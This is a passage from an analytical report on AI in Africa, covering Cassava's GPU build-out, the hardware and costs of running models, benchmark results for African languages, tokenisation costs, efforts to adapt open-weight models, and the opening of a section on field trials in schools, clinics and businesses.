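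Tsado and Lee's prices are also out of date. In their post, $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an A100, a GPU from 2020, or roughly $17 an hour. Manouan and colleagues put the price of reserving the newer H100 in September 2025 at a little over $2.20 an hour. At that price, $1,000 a month buys about 15 hours a day. Tsado and Lee may have priced a whole machine with eight GPUs, since cloud companies often rent A100s that way. Either way, a start-up with $1,000 a month can now do much more than the post suggests.

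The World Economic Forum estimates unmet demand for model training at 7 million GPU-hours over three years. About 270 GPUs running continuously for that period could supply all of it, a small fraction of the number one company has already installed in Cape Town. Either training demand is modest, or the estimate misses most of it. The estimate also excludes inference, which probably accounts for much more demand than training.

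### Cassava's installed and planned GPUs

The company in Cape Town is Cassava Technologies, a telecoms and data-centre group founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. It calls its GPU sites "AI factories", Nvidia's term for AI data centres. In 2025, Verdict's *Cassava Technologies to invest $720m in African AI factory with Nvidia* reported that the group would install 3,000 GPUs in South Africa by June 2025 and 12,000 across Africa within three to four years.

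Accounts of what happened next conflict. News Ghana's *NVIDIA Investment Propels Cassava's Continental AI Infrastructure Push* dates the first phase's launch to June 2025, as promised. But in 2026 ITWeb described the Cape Town site as still preparing to go live, with a first deployment in place and further services due over the following four to six weeks. Bannier's *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* reports that in November 2026 the head of Cassava's data-centre business said Cape Town had more than 2,000 GPUs. So 17 months after its deadline, Cassava had installed roughly two-thirds of the chips promised for the first phase, and a sixth of the 12,000.

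| Site or plan | Size | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cape Town | More than 2,000 GPUs | Installed |
| Johannesburg | Space for 20 megawatts | No date for construction or opening |
| South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco together | 12,000 GPUs, including Cape Town's | Planned, at a cost of up to $720 million |
| Egypt, with Vodafone Business and the engineering firm Elsewedy Electric | 20 megawatts within three years, later up to 200 | Planned |
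| All of Africa by 2030 | 40,000 GPUs, needing over 100 megawatts | An ambition |

The Herald Ghana explains that the $720 million is the projected funding needed for the processors and the infrastructure around them, rather than money already spent. It equals $60,000 for each of the 12,000 GPUs, the top of Verdict's price range for one GPU. At $45,000 to $60,000 each, 40,000 GPUs would cost $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion. Cassava is in talks to raise up to $1 billion from investors in the United States and the Middle East but has not concluded a deal, according to *Strive Masiyiwa's Cassava Technologies Seeks $1B for African AI Hubs* (Musonza, 2026). Ziaad Suleman, who runs Cassava in South Africa and Botswana, told Bannier that the final number of GPUs would depend on what customers need and how the technology changes.

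Bannier also reports that Cassava's sites reached capacity sooner than the company expected. This is the best sign so far that businesses will pay for GPUs in Africa, but the information comes from a company that is looking for investors. Some of the customers may also be outside Africa. In 2025 Cassava's chief executive said the group could sell surplus capacity to other Nvidia cloud clients around the world, and Cassava has not published a breakdown of its customers by location.

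Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and is near Memphis in the United States. In September 2026, Musk said it had 550,000 chips and would have another 220,000 within a week, according to The Straits Times' *Musk’s SpaceX in talks to borrow US$40 billion to buy Nvidia chips*. The 550,000 chips are about 275 times as many as Cape Town had two months later. The 40,000 GPUs that Cassava hopes to have by 2030 would be about 7% of the September figure.

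Manouan and colleagues estimate that Meta used 16,000 H100s for about three months to train the largest version of Llama 3, released in 2024. If Cape Town's 2,000 GPUs match the H100, they would need about two years for the same job, and the model would be obsolete long before training finished. But they can fine-tune many smaller models at once, or answer questions for a large number of users.

*Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* argues that Africa's shortage of power limits its compute, and points out that OpenAI's Stargate programme aims for 10,000 megawatts, more than Ethiopia's total generating capacity of about 9,500. Cassava's goal for 2030 is much smaller, at a little over 100 megawatts, or about 1% of Ethiopia's capacity. At this scale, a reliable supply matters more than total capacity. Manouan and colleagues note that many grids in the region cannot deliver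 steady power, and that diesel backup is expensive. Some developers therefore plan to build at the source of the power. One Ugandan project would put a 100-megawatt site inside the Karuma hydropower station, and Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 have announced a data centre in Kenya that would run on geothermal energy.

Chips also have to reach the continent, and US export rules have at times made them harder to buy.

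### Reselling American models

Cassava sells access to models as well as to GPUs. In November 2025 it launched the Cassava AI Multi-Model Exchange, or CAIMEx, which connects mobile operators to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through a single interface. The exchange was then in a pilot phase, according to bne IntelliNews' *Cassava launches Africa’s first telecom AI exchange linking OpenAI, Google and Anthropic* (2025). TelecomTV's *Cassava gives its AI factories a local flavour* reported that it was also open to developers by March 2026.

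A developer in Lusaka who uses CAIMEx sends a question to Cassava's interface, which passes it to the chosen model and returns the answer. The developer deals with one African supplier instead of several American ones and can switch models without rewriting much software. A mobile operator can build the models into services for its subscribers. But both the developer and the operator then depend on one more company that can cut them off.

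Cassava Technologies also promises that data stays within Africa because its own regional sites host all the services. But a question to a closed model has to go to its developer's computers. The promise can therefore hold only for storage and for models whose weights Cassava has, unless the American companies have agreed to run their models on Cassava's premises.

In October 2026 Cassava began to offer Nemotron, a family of open-weight models from Nvidia, on its own GPUs. IT-Online's *Cassava scales its AI offerings* (2026) describes these models as locally hosted and distinguishes between Cassava-hosted and third-party models on the exchange. The difference matters to a hospital with confidential records, because its questions to Nemotron can stay on a machine in Cape Town and no American developer can end the service.

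Nvidia owns part of Cassava, sells it GPUs and makes the open-weight models that run on them. Google is also a shareholder, and its Gemini models are available on the exchange.

### The hardware for an open-weight model

Anyone who wants to run a downloaded model without Cassava or a foreign cloud needs a machine with enough memory to hold it. The amount depends on the number of weights, which engineers also call parameters, and on how many bits store each one:

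memory in bytes = parameters × bits ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for newly released models. Quantising it to 4 bits per parameter cuts this to 4 GB (8 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte). At 4 bits, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 GB, and one with 1 trillion takes up 500 GB.

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Suitable machine | Rough price | Rough power draw |
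|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | A good phone or a laptop with at least 8 GB of memory | A few hundred dollars | A few watts for a phone, tens of watts for a laptop |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | A workstation with two 24 GB gaming GPUs | $3,200 for the GPUs at their launch price | 900 watts for the GPUs |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight 80 GB GPUs | $320,000 to $480,000 for the GPUs | 5,600 watts for the GPUs, about 10,000 for the server |

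The workstation prices are for Nvidia's RTX 4090, which cost $1,599 when it came out in 2022. The server prices assume $40,000 to $60,000 per GPU. The lower figure is the price of Nvidia's most powerful chips in GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide*, and the higher one is from Verdict. Prices change often, and buyers in Africa may pay considerably more. GSMA mentions high import taxes in Ethiopia and the fall of the naira in Nigeria.

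Every machine also needs spare memory for the conversation. A phone with exactly 4 GB could not run the smallest model in the table, because the phone's operating system and other apps need memory too. InkubaLM, which has 400 million parameters, takes only 0.2 GB at 4 bits per parameter and would fit on almost any smartphone, but it can do far less.

Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each piece of text. For example, NVIDIA describes Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, as having 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. This makes the model much faster, but the machine still has to store all 816 billion, which takes 408 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The eight-GPU server could hold that, but not the 816 GB needed at 8 bits.

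GSMA calculates that a GPU costs 75% of a year's GDP per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. Kenya's GDP per person is roughly $2,000, so the GPU must be a gaming model that costs about $1,500. A $40,000 chip would cost about twenty times Kenya's annual GDP per person.

Most African firms therefore cannot afford to buy a server, and renting one is expensive unless they use it heavily. Eight H100s at $2.20 an hour each cost $17.60 an hour, or nearly $13,000 for a month of continuous use. A company that needs a few thousand answers a day would do better to pay a provider that hosts the same open-weight model and spreads the cost of the GPUs over many customers, but it would lose most of the independence that made open weights attractive. Running the 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop avoids this choice at a price a clinic could afford, but only for tasks a small model can do well.

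### Electricity, phones and data

Most people use hosted models and need only a charged phone, a signal and some data, but even these are scarce. Almost 600 million Africans have no electricity, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*. Manouan and colleagues cite survey results in which fewer than half of Africans get power from a reliable grid connection. A home without electricity may still be online, because a small solar panel or a paid kiosk can keep a phone charged, but such a panel could not power a workstation with two GPUs.

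Agbeyangi and Lukose bring together figures on connections, mostly from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and from GSMA. In 2025, 36% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with 74% worldwide. The ITU's figure for 2024 was 38%, but the apparent fall probably reflects revised estimates. Country figures vary widely, with 79.6% in South Africa, 48% in Kenya and 45.5% in Nigeria. The Kenyan figure is well above the 36% implied by Microsoft's tables in the previous section, so even the number of Kenyans who could be using AI is uncertain.

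Figures for network coverage are also uncertain. Agbeyangi and Lukose put 4G coverage in 2024 at 52% of Africa's population in one passage and about 65% of sub-Saharan Africa's in another. A text chatbot works on 3G, which reaches more people, so 4G matters mainly for voice, images and large downloads. About 14% of the continent's rural population has no mobile broadband of any kind.

Roughly half of the region's people have smartphones, on one estimate that Agbeyangi and Lukose cite, and about 70% do in Kenya. GSMA expects smartphones to make up 88% of the region's connections by 2030, but many people have more than one SIM card, so this is not the share of people who will have a smartphone. Kenya already has more than 100 phone connections for every 100 people, though only about half of its people are online. Counts of owners can also understate access, because people share phones. If a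 family of five has one smartphone, such a count records one person with access to a chatbot, while all five may use it for homework or to ask about a sick cow. Inventories also miss people who ask a neighbour to type a question for them.

In 2023 a gigabyte of mobile data cost about 5% of average monthly income across Africa, more than double a UN commission's 2% target. If a text question and its answer take 100 kilobytes, a generous estimate, one gigabyte covers 10,000 exchanges. Downloading an 8-billion-parameter model takes 4 GB, which would cost a fifth of a month's income at the average price, although one person could download it over a university's connection and pass it on by memory card.

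### One month's budget in Nigeria

A hypothetical shop assistant in Lagos earns ₦70,000 a month, the minimum wage Nigeria set in 2024, and subscribes to ChatGPT Go at its launch price of ₦7,000. The other costs in her budget are illustrative assumptions.

| Item | Monthly cost | Share of her wage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go | ₦7,000 | 10% |
| Mobile data, 3 GB at ₦1,000 each | ₦3,000 | 4% |
| Smartphone for ₦108,000, spread over three years | ₦3,000 | 4% |
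| Charging | ₦1,000 | 1% |
| **Total** | **₦14,000** | **20%** |

An office worker in London would barely notice the same $4.71 subscription. Using the free version of ChatGPT halves the Nigerian user's costs. If she already has a phone and buys data for WhatsApp, the free version adds almost nothing to her spending. But her cousin without a smartphone would need ₦7,000 a month to use even a free chatbot, and would probably have to pay for the phone all at once.

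Mustafa Ehsan, whose research firm Convly tracks the prices of 33 models, told Nairametrics that a workload costing a Nigerian start-up about $1,750 a month on a premium American model costs about $21 on one of the cheapest capable alternatives (*Why Africa doesn't need to build frontier AI models first*, 2026). He concludes that access to models is no longer the barrier it was two years ago.

Both models are on sale now, so the difference between these two prices shows how much a company can save by accepting a cheaper model, not how far prices have fallen over time. The cheaper model may be worse at some of the company's tasks, particularly in a local language. As an example of change over time, Ehsan cites the predecessor of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which was among the best available a year earlier and is now three times cheaper. A firm that can accept last year's quality therefore gets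 a large discount by waiting.

API prices are usually in dollars, which makes them unpredictable for a company that earns naira. The premium model costs ₦2.6 million a month at the exchange rate implied by the launch price of ChatGPT Go. If the naira lost a third of its value against the dollar, the bill would rise to ₦3.9 million. The bill for the cheap model would rise from about ₦31,000 to ₦47,000, which most start-ups could absorb. OpenAI charges for ChatGPT Go in naira, so it bears the loss on that product until it raises the price.

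Customers who can afford cloud and AI services may still have trouble paying for them. Manouan and colleagues cite 2021 World Bank data showing that only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card. Debit cards are more common, so this figure understates how many people can pay online, but banks often limit foreign payments when dollars are short. GSMA notes that foreign-exchange restrictions hamper access to cloud services in Ethiopia. Mobile money is far more common than credit cards, but few cloud companies accept it. Bundles that people buy with mobile money, such as the one from M-PESA and Gebeya, avoid the problem for consumers. Resellers such as Cassava could do the same for firms if they bill in local currency.

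Cassava also tries to reduce the computing its customers need. Its Token Optimiser reuses material that a model has already processed. If a clinic's software attaches the same ten pages of treatment guidelines to every question, for instance, the model need not process them again each time. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Such savings matter more in many African languages, which need more tokens than English for the same text.

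Falling AI prices reduce only part of what users pay. If ChatGPT Go became 90% cheaper, the shop assistant's monthly costs would fall from ₦14,000 to ₦7,700, and no further cut could bring them below ₦7,000. The prices of phones, data and electricity depend on import duties, network costs and fuel. A cheaper subscription doesn't help someone who is offline, but cheaper models can still reach such people through services like PROMPTS, where the operator pays for the computing. A charity whose bill falls from $1,750 to $21 can use the savings to pay nurses.

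## Tests of models in African languages

A cheap model is of little use to a clinic if it answers badly in its patients' language. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and a 2025 review that Vota cites found that language models meaningfully support only about 42 of them. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, to measure how well a model handles a language and compare its score with those of other models.

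### Translated and local tests

Many African-language benchmarks are translations from English. A common source is MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. Professional translators put these questions into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, for MMMLU. Global-MMLU covers 42 languages, nine of them from sub-Saharan Africa. *IrokoBench* (2024) contains human translations of three smaller tests into about 16 African languages. One covers school arithmetic, another has exam questions in five subjects, and the third tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

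Other tests use text that Africans wrote for their own purposes, such as tweets or news stories, labelled by speakers of the language. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) brings together 22 datasets of both kinds, covering 15 tasks and 64 languages. Tests built from local text tend to be small. NaijaRC, a reading test in three Nigerian languages, has 357 questions in total, while MMMLU has 14,042 per language.

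Translation can move a score in either direction. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026), a study of Chinese benchmarks, expresses the effect as a sum:

score on the translated test − score on a naturally written test = T + E

T is the "translation tax", the points a model gains because the translation still has the structure of English, which gives the model clues. E is the effect of translation errors, which lower the score. Suppose a model would get 70% on questions written by a Yoruba teacher. If English-sounding phrases add 6 points and mistranslations subtract 9, it scores 67% on the translation. Researchers see only the 67%, because nobody has written the natural version of these questions.

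Earlier studies reviewed in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) found that machine-translated tests usually rank models in much the same order as human-translated ones but overstate scores in low-resource languages, those with little digital text. Tests adapted to local conditions also match people's preferences between models better than translated tests do.

Even a perfectly translated test keeps its original subject matter. A question about American law is still about American law in Yoruba, but a Nigerian user is more likely to ask about a land title in Ibadan.

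### How far models trail English

AfroBench (Ojo et al.) is the broadest comparison of closed and open-weight models, but its main results are for models from 2024 and are now out of date. It compares the models' performance in English and 14 African languages on seven of its tasks.

| Model (2024) | Type | English | Average of 14 African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
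| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 82.6 | 62.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Open-weight | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open-weight | 80.0 | 39.9 | 40.1 |

In English, the open-weight models were nearly as good as the closed ones, but in African languages they were more than 19 points worse. Scores fell most in arithmetic, where Gemma 2 27B solved 85.6% of the problems in English and 30.6% of the same problems in African languages. Scores were also higher in languages with more text on the web. Swahili, with over 2.4 gigabytes in the collection that Ojo and colleagues used to gauge this, had the highest scores of the 14 languages, and Wolof, with 5 megabytes, had the lowest.

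Small differences between such scores mean little, because the scores depend on how the researcher words the instructions. In one of *IrokoBench*'s tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 60% across 16 African languages with one set of instructions and below 49% with another. Ojo and colleagues report each model's best result from up to five wordings. This is fair to the models, but an ordinary user would not try that many.

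Closed models have since improved a great deal. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic published Global-MMLU scores for its own models and two rivals.

| Language | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.4% | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Swahili | 90.6% | 88.7% | 88.9% |
| Amharic | 90.3% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| Somali | 90.0% | 87.9% | 83.3% |
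| Malagasy | 89.8% | 88.2% | 86.4% |
| Shona | 89.3% | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| Hausa | 88.8% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| Igbo | 88.1% | 85.3% | 80.8% |
| Chichewa | 88.0% | 85.5% | 81.3% |
| Yoruba | 86.2% | 82.4% | 81.3% |
| *Average of the nine African languages* | 89.0% | 86.7% | 84.5% |

On average, Gemini 3 Pro scored 5.4 points lower in the African languages than in English, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 6.4 points lower. GPT-4o had trailed by 25 points on AfroBench's exam questions, which also come from MMLU. Gemini 3 Pro still made more than twice as many mistakes in Yoruba as in English, getting 13.8% of the questions wrong compared with 5.6%. Anthropic chose the settings for all the models, but there is no sign that it favoured its own, since Google's model did best.

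By November 2026 the gap had nearly closed for the best Claude model. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each model's Global-MMLU score in other languages as a percentage of its English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. If it answered 95% of the English questions correctly, for example, it would get about 93.6% of the Yoruba ones right.

Smaller models lose more of their English score in African languages than larger models do. Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 94.0% of its English score in Swahili and 87.0% in Yoruba. In the February figures, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 86.6% in Yoruba on the same scale, so a small model took about nine months to match a much larger one. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* listed Claude Opus 4 at 78.9% in Yoruba and Claude Haiku 3.5 at 46.1%, but those older results come from the MMMLU translation and are only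 roughly comparable.

Global-MMLU may soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across all 42 languages, about the same as the leading models' English scores in February. MMLU's questions have also been public for years. Ojo and colleagues warn that developers disclose too little about their training data for anyone to know how much a high score depends on questions the model has already seen.

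Some newer tests use African subject matter. *AfrIFact* (2026), for example, tests whether models can check claims on cultural topics in African languages. Its main comparison is between GPT-5.2 and open-weight models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, such as Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 14B. These models are small enough to run on a workstation, so the comparison does not measure how far the best open-weight models trail the closed ones. Much larger open-weight models, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, would probably do better.

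Models tend to understand African languages better than they write them. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that the older Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but that translation was harder because it also requires writing. In *AfriScience-MT* (2026), a test of scientific translation, Gemini 3.1 scored 55.7 from Yoruba into English but only 20.0 from English into Yoruba. The scoring method may partly explain the low Yoruba score, because Yoruba uses many tone marks and a method that compares characters would penalise a readable translation that left them out. GPT-4o also scored 20.0 into Yoruba, although Gemini 3.1 was far better than GPT-4o at writing Amharic (41.7 against 30.1).

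Grammatical analysis is harder still. *AfriSUD* (2026) tested models against researchers' grammatical labels for sentences in nine African languages. Given one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified the part of speech of 82.6% of words. It identified which other word each word depended on in 69.7% of cases, compared with 56.5% for GPT-5.2. Gemini's best language for parts of speech was Wolof, the lowest-scoring language in AfroBench, so a single test is not a reliable way to rank languages. Few users need a chatbot to parse a sentence, but a model that attaches "not" to the wrong word may also misinterpret a question about medicine.

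### Why a Yoruba question costs more

Good answers in an African language can also cost more than good answers in English. Before a model can process a sentence, a program called a tokeniser splits it into pieces called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Developers typically build this vocabulary by starting with single bytes, the basic units of computer storage, and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of text. English dominates most samples, so common English words become single tokens. Yoruba words appear too rarely for many of their pieces to be merged, so the tokeniser splits them into several tokens.

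Take half of an arithmetic problem that Ojo and colleagues quote from AfroBench:

- English: "After 15 days, how many flowers does he have if 5 did not grow?"
- Yoruba: "Lẹ́yìn ọjọ́ 15, òdòdó mélòó ní ó ní tí 5 ò bá wù?"

| | English | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, counting a letter and its marks as one | 63 | 47 |
| Bytes | 63 | 71 |
| Tokens (illustrative) | 16 | 28 |

The Yoruba sentence is a quarter shorter on the page but uses more bytes, because an unmarked letter takes one byte and a marked letter takes two to five. The token counts are estimates based on one token for each English word, number and punctuation mark. For Yoruba, the estimate is based on a tokeniser that has whole tokens for the seven short words but splits each of the other four, including *òdòdó* (flower), into four or five pieces. Real tokenisers differ, and newer ones often have larger vocabularies that handle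 African languages better.

With these counts, the Yoruba question costs 75% more than the English one. If the answer also needs 75% more tokens, it takes 75% longer to appear, because a model writes one token at a time. A start-up that pays $21 a month for a workload in English would pay about $37 for the same workload in Yoruba. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of low-resource languages pay more per unit of useful output.

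Amharic has a different problem, because each character of its script takes three bytes. The greeting ሰላም (*selam*) has three characters but nine bytes, so a tokeniser that had learned no Amharic merges would need nine tokens for it, while "hello" usually needs one. Some tokenisers cannot handle a language's text at all, which is why Ojo and colleagues had to replace one of their models for Fon, a language of Benin.

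The choice of model can affect cost more than the language does, however. Many models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers commonly charge for those tokens too. On a sample of English questions from Global-MMLU, Anthropic found that Gemini 3 Pro typically used 1,078 reasoning tokens per question, more than eight times as many as GPT-5.2 Pro, which used 127. Gemini's lead in the nine African languages was about two points. Reasoning does improve results, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher across all 42 languages with maximum reasoning than with none. All the high Claude scores above come from the maximum setting, so a clinic that turns reasoning down to save money can expect worse answers.

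### Adapting open-weight models

A developer can try to improve an open-weight model's grasp of a language instead of waiting for the next release. The usual first step is continued pre-training, which adjusts the model's weights to predict large amounts of ordinary text in the target language. The second is instruction tuning, which fine-tunes the model on sample requests with good replies so that it learns to respond usefully. Developers often add English, code and mathematics to the training data so that the model keeps its existing skills.

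Awarri Technologies, a Nigerian company, developed N-ATLaS with the federal communications ministry and the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. *NaijaFacts* (2026) describes it as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3 8B that supports English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Its makers report about 200,000 instruction samples for each of the three Nigerian languages. Anyone can download the model, and it is small enough to run on a laptop once quantised. The number of samples reflects the effort put into the model, but other adaptations of Llama 3 8B show that such effort does not guarantee a better model.

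One of these is AfroLlama, which Jacaranda Health, the charity behind PROMPTS, adapted to Swahili, Xhosa, Zulu, Yoruba and Hausa. On the full AfroBench it averaged 19.3, against 28.6 for the original Llama 3 8B. It beat the original on a few tasks, including science questions (37.2 against 32.0). But it scored zero at identifying parts of speech, which suggests that it had partly lost the ability to follow unfamiliar instructions or give answers in the required format. It also had not been adapted to most of AfroBench's 64 languages. LLaMaX, which other developers made by further training Llama 3 8B on about 100 languages, averaged 30.0, only 1.4 points more than the original.

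AfroBench does not test whether a model can recognise a dangerous headache in pregnancy, so AfroLlama's low score does not mean that Jacaranda's health service gives bad answers. A charity can sensibly accept a model that is worse at most tasks if it is better at the task its users need.

Ojo and colleagues found that, where a task had training data, small models fine-tuned for that task alone beat the best general model of 2024 by about 11.5 points on average. A small specialised model scored 93.7% at recognising what a user wanted from a short request, such as one to freeze a bank account, while GPT-4o scored 74.0%. Specialised models may have lost some of that advantage as general ones improved, but they remain far cheaper to run.

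*AfriqueLLM* (2026) describes a broader adaptation of newer models, with continued pre-training of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 at sizes between 4 and 14 billion parameters. The developers included Qwen because it is strong in mathematics, although its support for African languages is limited. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), another group tested the adapted models as language tutors, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and found them worse than the original models.

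*AFRILANGTUTOR* attributes this to a mismatch with the task, which was to teach African languages to English speakers and so required good explanations in English. A lack of instruction tuning could be another reason, since *AfriqueLLM* says its models had none and tutoring depends heavily on following instructions. Either way, the result is weak evidence against adaptation in general, but developers have good reason to test an adapted model against the original on the intended task before using it.

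### Do models trained from scratch do better?

A more expensive option is to train a new model entirely on local languages. Fitzgerald reports in *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* that Gaurav Nayyar, a co-author of the World Bank's 2026 report, said models trained from scratch on local languages and dialects now perform better in those languages than "some of the other models". Alongside this claim, the article mentions Falcon, a family of models from the United Arab Emirates, a country with far more money and computing power than any African developer.

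The closest African case is InkubaLM, which Lelapa AI trained from scratch in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Yoruba, Hausa and Swahili. Adan and colleagues report that Lelapa used eight A100 GPUs, accessed through free Microsoft Azure credits. InkubaLM has 400 million parameters, a twentieth as many as N-ATLaS, and can store far less knowledge than a frontier model. Frontier models now answer exam questions in Yoruba, Hausa and Swahili nearly as well as in English, and InkubaLM is very unlikely to match them.

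Nayyar's claim could still be true of general models of a similar size, or of a narrow task such as judging whether a tweet is positive. Because the claim is limited by the word "some", a few examples would be enough to make it true. The good results of small specialised models in AfroBench only partly support it, because many of those models, including AfroXLMR, began as general multilingual models that researchers then adapted. Their results support specialising on good local data, which does not require training a model from scratch.

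The technical advantage of training from scratch is that the developer can build a tokeniser for the target languages, which reduces the number of tokens and makes a small model faster. Most African organisations, though, would probably do better to adapt an existing model for a particular task, because they would keep the knowledge that someone else paid to train into it. A frontier model used through an API is likely to be better for open-ended questions.

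### Speech, mixed languages and local facts

Nearly all the scores above come from written text in a single language, but a patient may prefer to speak or be unable to read. Speech adds another source of error, because software must recognise the words before a language model can answer them. Accents and background noise make recognition harder. A model's score on Yoruba exam questions is therefore weak evidence of how a Yoruba voice line would perform.

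Many people also switch languages within a sentence. A mother in Nairobi might write to a clinic in Swahili mixed with English medical terms, abbreviations and slang. Translated exam questions contain none of this. Some tests come closer to ordinary writing. AfriSUD includes Nigerian Pidgin, and AfroBench has a task in which a model must restore missing diacritics in languages such as Yoruba, which people often type without them. GPT-4o scored 54.9 on that task, compared with 79.4 for models trained for it.

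Local knowledge has to be tested separately from language ability. If a model gives the wrong answer when asked in Hausa who governs Kano State, it may handle Hausa poorly, or it may lack the information in any language. *NaijaFacts* is a framework for distinguishing these two causes. If the model is right in English but wrong in Hausa, the problem is language, and training on Hausa text may help. If it is wrong in both, it needs better information about Nigeria, which a developer might supply by connecting it to a reliable source. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) extends tests of cultural knowledge beyond text.

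Recognising hate speech can require local knowledge as well as knowledge of the language. Ojo and colleagues describe a Yoruba tweet that insulted the intelligence of Igbo people. Gemini 1.5 Pro first labelled it as merely abusive, apparently because it detected the insult but not that the target was an ethnic group. After being given five labelled examples, it correctly classified the tweet as hate speech. A platform that relied on the first label could underestimate ethnic incitement before an election.

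*Next-Billion AI Index* (Rawat, He and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with people who deploy AI in the Global South, who found standard benchmarks insufficient for local conditions and moved towards tests that involved their own users. A clinic could run such a test cheaply by collecting a few hundred real questions, removing the patients' names and asking its nurses to grade several models' answers.

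### Who is able to run the tests

Running a large benchmark costs more. Ojo and colleagues spent about $6,200 on AfroBench, with about $2,500 going to each of the two closed models and $1,200 to a service that hosts open-weight ones. They had to leave out other models because of the cost, and each new model release makes part of the work out of date. The benchmark's coverage is also uneven, since 60% of its 64 languages appear in fewer than five of the datasets.

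Adan and colleagues studied 12 projects that evaluated AI for African languages or settings between late 2022 and 2025. They distinguish control over a test's design from control over the computers, models and money needed to run it. The African teams behind AfroBench and IrokoBench designed their own tests but depended on temporary credits from companies, and IrokoBench drew on five separate sources. No project had documented access to a closed model before its release, so African evaluators could report a problem only after the public had the model.

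Only two of the projects had a high degree of independence. One was a South African study of sentiment in social media posts, which used university hardware and some rented computing. The other was a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which used about 20 GPU-hours from a foundation grant. At $2.20 an hour, the H100 reservation price given in the previous section, those hours would cost $44. For small studies like this, paying people who can design a test and label recordings is a bigger obstacle than paying for GPUs.

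Kenya is the only African member of an international network of government AI safety institutes. In a joint exercise in early 2025, Singapore's institute ran all the language tests on its own platform, while Kenyan staff labelled and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In a second exercise that July, the Kenyans also designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the published reports do not record them running any models. Canada, a rich country, had a similar role, so national income does not fully explain how the work was divided.

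The second exercise used AI models to grade other models' answers, and this grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot bad grading in Kiswahili, but the institutes leading the exercise controlled the grading tools. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has dedicated computing power, which it would need to repeat the tests whenever a company updates its model.

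## Field trials: what happened when African users were given AI tools

A model that answers exam questions well in Swahili will not necessarily improve a clinic's care or a pupil's marks. Researchers can test whether it does by giving the tool to a randomly chosen group and comparing them with people who carry on as before. Any later difference too large to be chance must come from the tool or from whatever came with it, such as computers, training or extra lessons. Four randomised trials in sub-Saharan Africa cover schools, clinics and small businesses.

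| Trial | Participants | Tool | Take-up | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, October to December 2025 | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Gemini, on shared tablets and computers in maths lessons | 69% of pupils reached the planned 12 hours | Ordinary maths lessons | +0.26 SD in maths |
| Edo State, Nigeria, June to July 2024 | 1,328 pupils in 9 schools | Microsoft Copilot (GPT-4), in computer labs after school | Average attendance of 72% | No extra lessons | +0.24 SD in English |
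| Penda Health, Kenya, April to July 2025 | 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients in 16 clinics | GPT-4o, inside the medical records software | Automatic checks; clinicians at least partly followed 77% of the serious alerts reviewed | The same software without the AI | No significant change in treatment failures |
| Small businesses, Kenya, 2023 | 640 owners | GPT-4, over WhatsApp | 88% asked at least one question | Business guides that they apparently did not read | No significant average change in revenue and profit |

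SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

All four tools ran closed models over the internet, so the trials are weak evidence about the smaller open-weight models that a school or clinic could run on its own machine. Lost connections interrupted lessons in both school trials, which is one reason to test models that run locally.

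### Gemini in maths lessons in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose which classes would use Gemini in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, and pupils worked on it in pairs, with one typing and the other taking notes. The class then discussed the results, and the teacher summed up. Pupils used Gemini's Guided Learning setting, which mostly responds with leading questions instead of answers.

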